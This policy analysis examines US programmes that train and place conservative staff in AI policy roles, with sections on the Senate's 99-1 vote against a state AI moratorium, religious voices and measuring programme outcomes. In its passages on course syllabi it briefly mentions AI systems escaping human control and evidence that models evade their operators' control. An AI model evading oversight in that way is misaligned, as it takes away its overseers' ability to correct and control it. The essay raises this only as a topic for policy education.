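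That study is encouraging for Horizon because the fellowships it examined also place people in government. Horizon's 90 per cent figure still does not measure the programme's effect, because Horizon does not report what happened to its rejected finalists. The study is a poor guide to part-time courses, whose students often already have policy jobs.

FAI has published the names and jobs of 38 people from the first two rounds of its eight-week course. Fifteen worked in Congress, three of them for the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much AI legislation. One of those three was the committee's general counsel, a post that an eight-week course would not qualify someone for. The list doesn't show which participants changed jobs afterwards, so it is better evidence of whom FAI can attract than of what the course did for them. Only two of the 15 had "AI" in their job titles, and both held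 those jobs through fellowships. The others may also have worked on AI, since a legislative assistant usually covers several subjects.

For the placement programmes, the party split of the hosts is easier to find than the politics of the fellows. The Washington Examiner counted more Horizon fellows placed with congressional Republicans than with Democrats. TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists on Capitol Hill, names every host. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026: eight in Democratic offices, six in Republican offices and one at a committee with no stated side. The hosts range from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left to Eric Schmitt on the right.

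These counts show that Republicans will accept outside experts when somebody else pays, but not that either programme has found many Republican experts. An engineer with no party ties can spend a useful year in a Republican office and still struggle to get a permanent job there.

### An aide's route to a specialist post

Suppose a legislative assistant to a Republican congressman has four years' experience, covers telecommunications and small business, and has just taken on AI as well. She wants to become a specialist on a committee. Existing programmes would help her with some of the steps:

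1. **Learning the basics (supported).** She could have taken R Street's course in June 2026 and GovAI's in September, then FAI's the following winter. Together they require between 88 and 96 hours, plus a weekend, and she could keep her job throughout.
2. **Producing work that other people can judge (partly supported).** GovAI says it may be able to arrange a part-time version of its research fellowship for government staff, at reduced pay. Horizon also runs a nine-month online Career Accelerator, which matches each participant with an experienced mentor, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The gap is time, because her office would have to release her from other work or she would have to do it in the evenings.
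3. **Working on AI full-time (supported, at a price).** She has enough experience to apply to Horizon as a full fellow. But she would have to give up a permanent job for a 12-month placement, and some Republican offices might object to Horizon's donors.
4. **Getting a permanent specialist post (a gap).** None of these programmes pays for one. A committee needs a vacancy and a chairman who wants to fill it with an AI specialist.

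The route is also slow. Horizon fellows apply in August and start work the following summer. If she applied in August 2027 and Horizon kept the same calendar, her placement would end in summer 2029, three years after her first class. Her congressman would have faced two elections by then.

FAI seems to have noticed the lack of placements for conservatives. MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement" among the projects FAI has offered to participants in MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. This is still only a suggested research project, and a working version would need Republican offices willing to take part and money for salaries.

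The aide would also lack technical expertise. Fewer than 100 hours of classes would teach her what to ask an AI company about its safety tests, but she could not check the answers herself. She would need help from a colleague with the background of a TechCongress fellow, or from somebody at the federal testing office whom her chairman trusted.

### The 99 to 1 vote

Large votes and unusual alliances have received far more attention than these programmes. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. The provision began as a ten-year ban on state rules, but lawmakers later changed it to limit certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure to states that held back from regulating AI.

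Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove the state AI moratorium. Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) lists her partners as the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey. Most Republican governors had also signed a letter against the moratorium.

Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Ted Cruz of Texas had spent the previous weekend negotiating a compromise with Blackburn. It would have lasted five years and spared some state laws, including those that protect children and musicians. Cruz said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. After she did, he abandoned it and voted with nearly everyone else to remove the provision. The only senator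 who voted to keep the provision, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the whole bill.

Opponents of the provision reached the same position for different reasons, as the prison reformers had. Governors were defending their states' powers, Blackburn spoke about children and entertainers, and AI safety advocates thought the provision would let companies escape accountability. They only had to agree to leave state laws alone. The governors and the safety advocates would probably have disagreed about what a federal law should require. Hurlburt and Polimedio found the same weakness in most of the alliances they studied.

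The argument over state laws also continued after the vote. FAI reports that the Justice Department has since joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, as one of FAI's scholars had urged.

### Religious leaders and the Pro-Human Assembly

Religious bodies have their own reasons to worry about AI. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution calling for human dignity to be central to any rules for the technology. *Antiqua et Nova*, a longer document the Vatican published in January 2025, says that people must stay responsible for decisions they make with AI and warns about autonomous weapons.

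Statements like these could help a conservative legislator explain a vote for AI safeguards to churchgoers. But Charles Colson also had volunteers who met prisoners, and some of those volunteers later lobbied for reform. Prison visits have no obvious equivalent in AI model testing, but churches know families whose children use chatbots, and church members may first take an interest in AI through them.

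Religious leaders from several denominations attended the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, according to WKNO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, organised the event. It had published 33 principles that March, including that humans should remain in charge of AI. Actors also took part, as did parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, but most of the coverage was about Sanders and Bannon.

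Sanders and Bannon agreed about the danger of AI and the power of AI companies, but disagreed about what to do. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology altogether. Doing both would be hard, since China has little reason to sign a treaty with a country that is trying to isolate it. Domestically, Sanders favoured legislation and Bannon favoured executive action by Trump, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026).

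Sanders's spokesperson said that Sanders and Bannon were not coordinating and did not wish to share the stage, according to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the "tech oligarchs"* (2026). The Italian newspaper is an imperfect source because it wrongly called the two men the organisers, but the denial fits what happened, since Bannon spoke after Sanders instead of alongside him. Bannon was friendlier and praised Sanders for doing "a great job of summarizing the risk".

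The assembly may still have helped people who want to work for Republicans on AI. If a colleague calls an aide's concerns left-wing, she can now point out that Trump's former strategist shares them. The assembly may also make a few offices more willing to host a specialist.

It did not train anyone for the work either man's plan would require. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would need a legal definition that covers dangerous systems without catching ordinary software. His treaty would need people who know how one country could check what AI systems another is training. Bannon's plan would need officials who can write export rules and trace smuggled chips. Agreeing that AI is dangerous does not qualify anyone for these specialised jobs.

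The workshop that Horizon and FAI planned for three weeks earlier was much smaller; its 2025 edition had 42 participants. The organisers say that some of them now work at or with the White House science office, the federal AI testing office, the House committee on competition with China and the Heritage Foundation. This is evidence about actual jobs, although the organisers chose the examples and some of these people might have got there without the workshop.

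### Objections to recruiting by party

People worried about AI risk might ask why they should help train conservatives who want AI to develop faster. FAI gives them some grounds for concern. Its course lists the chief technology officer of Palantir, a defence-software company, among its speakers, and its "Safety & Family" session is about children. FAI has also launched a legal project to defend AI from "government overreach", and Dean Ball, one of its best-known scholars, is joining OpenAI while staying on at FAI as an unpaid or part-time non-resident fellow.

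FAI's record is more mixed than this suggests. Ball and two colleagues led an open letter asking Congress to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, because AI could make it easier to build biological weapons. FAI has also supported $100 million for the federal testing office and voluntary tests of powerful models before release, though it opposes a mandatory licence. A fellow who adopted all of FAI's positions would favour fast development but still want the government to look for the worst dangers. FAI is therefore a poor choice for funders who want votes for a pause, but its students are the right people to teach if the goal is for Republican offices to understand the risks, even if many of those students end up disagreeing with the funders.

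Separate recruitment could also harden party lines. If young staff on each side first learn about AI as a question of what their party should think, they may find it harder to change their minds later. Democrats are organising too, with former Obama and Biden officials launching the American Innovation Policy Forum in July 2026 to define a centre-left position on AI, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026).

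Refusing to recruit by party would not prevent this, because congressional offices already hire that way. A candidate without conservative credentials will rarely get a job in a Republican office, so the job will go to someone who knows less about AI. The risk is smaller if people from separate courses later work together, as they can in the AI Policy Leadership Network. Dinners and a trip to San Francisco are probably not enough. Asking a Republican and a Democratic fellow to draft a bill or analyse a safety test together would be a better test of whether they can cooperate.

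A more serious worry is that organisers will keep both parties comfortable by leaving out the most severe risks. The advertised topics give this worry some support. R Street's sample syllabus has an evening on cybersecurity and national security and others on elections, energy and public health. The joint workshop lists chips, research funding, jobs and free speech. Neither list mentions AI systems that escape human control, although teachers may well raise the subject, and the workshop's list is explicitly incomplete.

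Courses can admit a balance of Republicans and Democrats without balancing the syllabus in this way. Every course could expect students to explain how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, what evidence there is that models evade their operators' control, and the best arguments that these dangers are exaggerated. GovAI's exam would be a good place to test this. A conservative who can explain all three and remains sceptical is more useful to a Republican senator than one who has learned only about chips and power stations.

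Finally, a recruit can become a token. An AI safety group might hire one Republican, put him on every panel and ignore his advice. Other Republicans would see that he had no influence, so he couldn't reassure them, and he might leave with a worse opinion of the group than when he arrived. Programmes that advertise how many Republican offices they have reached also invite the suspicion that they want Republicans only for show.

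Conservatives run FAI's fellowship and choose its students, so it largely avoids this problem. Bipartisan groups could reduce it by putting conservatives in charge of admissions, budgets or research, rather than only outreach. They should also hire more than one conservative, so that those who disagree with the rest of the staff can discuss it with each other and no one person has to represent all conservatives.

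### What the programmes should measure

Most of these objections depend on facts that the programmes could collect. Attendance and enthusiasm are easy to measure but aren't very informative. Nearly 90 per cent of people at the 2025 workshop said it had made them more excited about a policy career, but this doesn't show how many of them started one.

The most useful measure of retention is the share of fellows still working on AI policy after one, three and five years, compared with finalists who narrowly missed a place. Horizon and GovAI already put applicants through work tests and interviews, so they know who these finalists are. They would have to follow up with people they turned down, which would be awkward but inexpensive.

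FAI would need to combine several rounds of a small fellowship, because one round would include too few people to measure its effect reliably. If half the people in each group would have taken government jobs anyway, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 30 percentage points between 20 fellows and 20 finalists about 4 per cent of the time. A real effect as large as the one Linos and colleagues found could easily go unnoticed.

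Programmes should also record which posts people hold, with dates. FAI could then distinguish the aide who became an AI specialist after the course from the general counsel who was already one of the committee's senior staff. Each entry should include the office's party and roughly how much of the job concerns AI.

Fellows' work is harder to measure because congressional aides rarely sign what they write. Fellows' memos are an exception, and a programme could remove the names and ask reviewers from both parties to mark them for accuracy and usefulness at the start and end of the fellowship. Supervisors could also report whether fellows had drafted bill text or prepared questions for a hearing, without disclosing the contents.

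Trust across offices should be visible in what the offices do. Horizon could publish how many hosts from each party ask for a second fellow, and how many hire the first one. An anonymous survey could ask Republican and Democratic staff which AI experts they had called in the past year and whether any came from the other side. Programmes could also check how many alumni in career posts, rather than political appointments, stay when a new president takes office. FAI can't do this before 2029, but Horizon could already check what happened to any alumni who were in federal agencies when Trump returned in January 2025.
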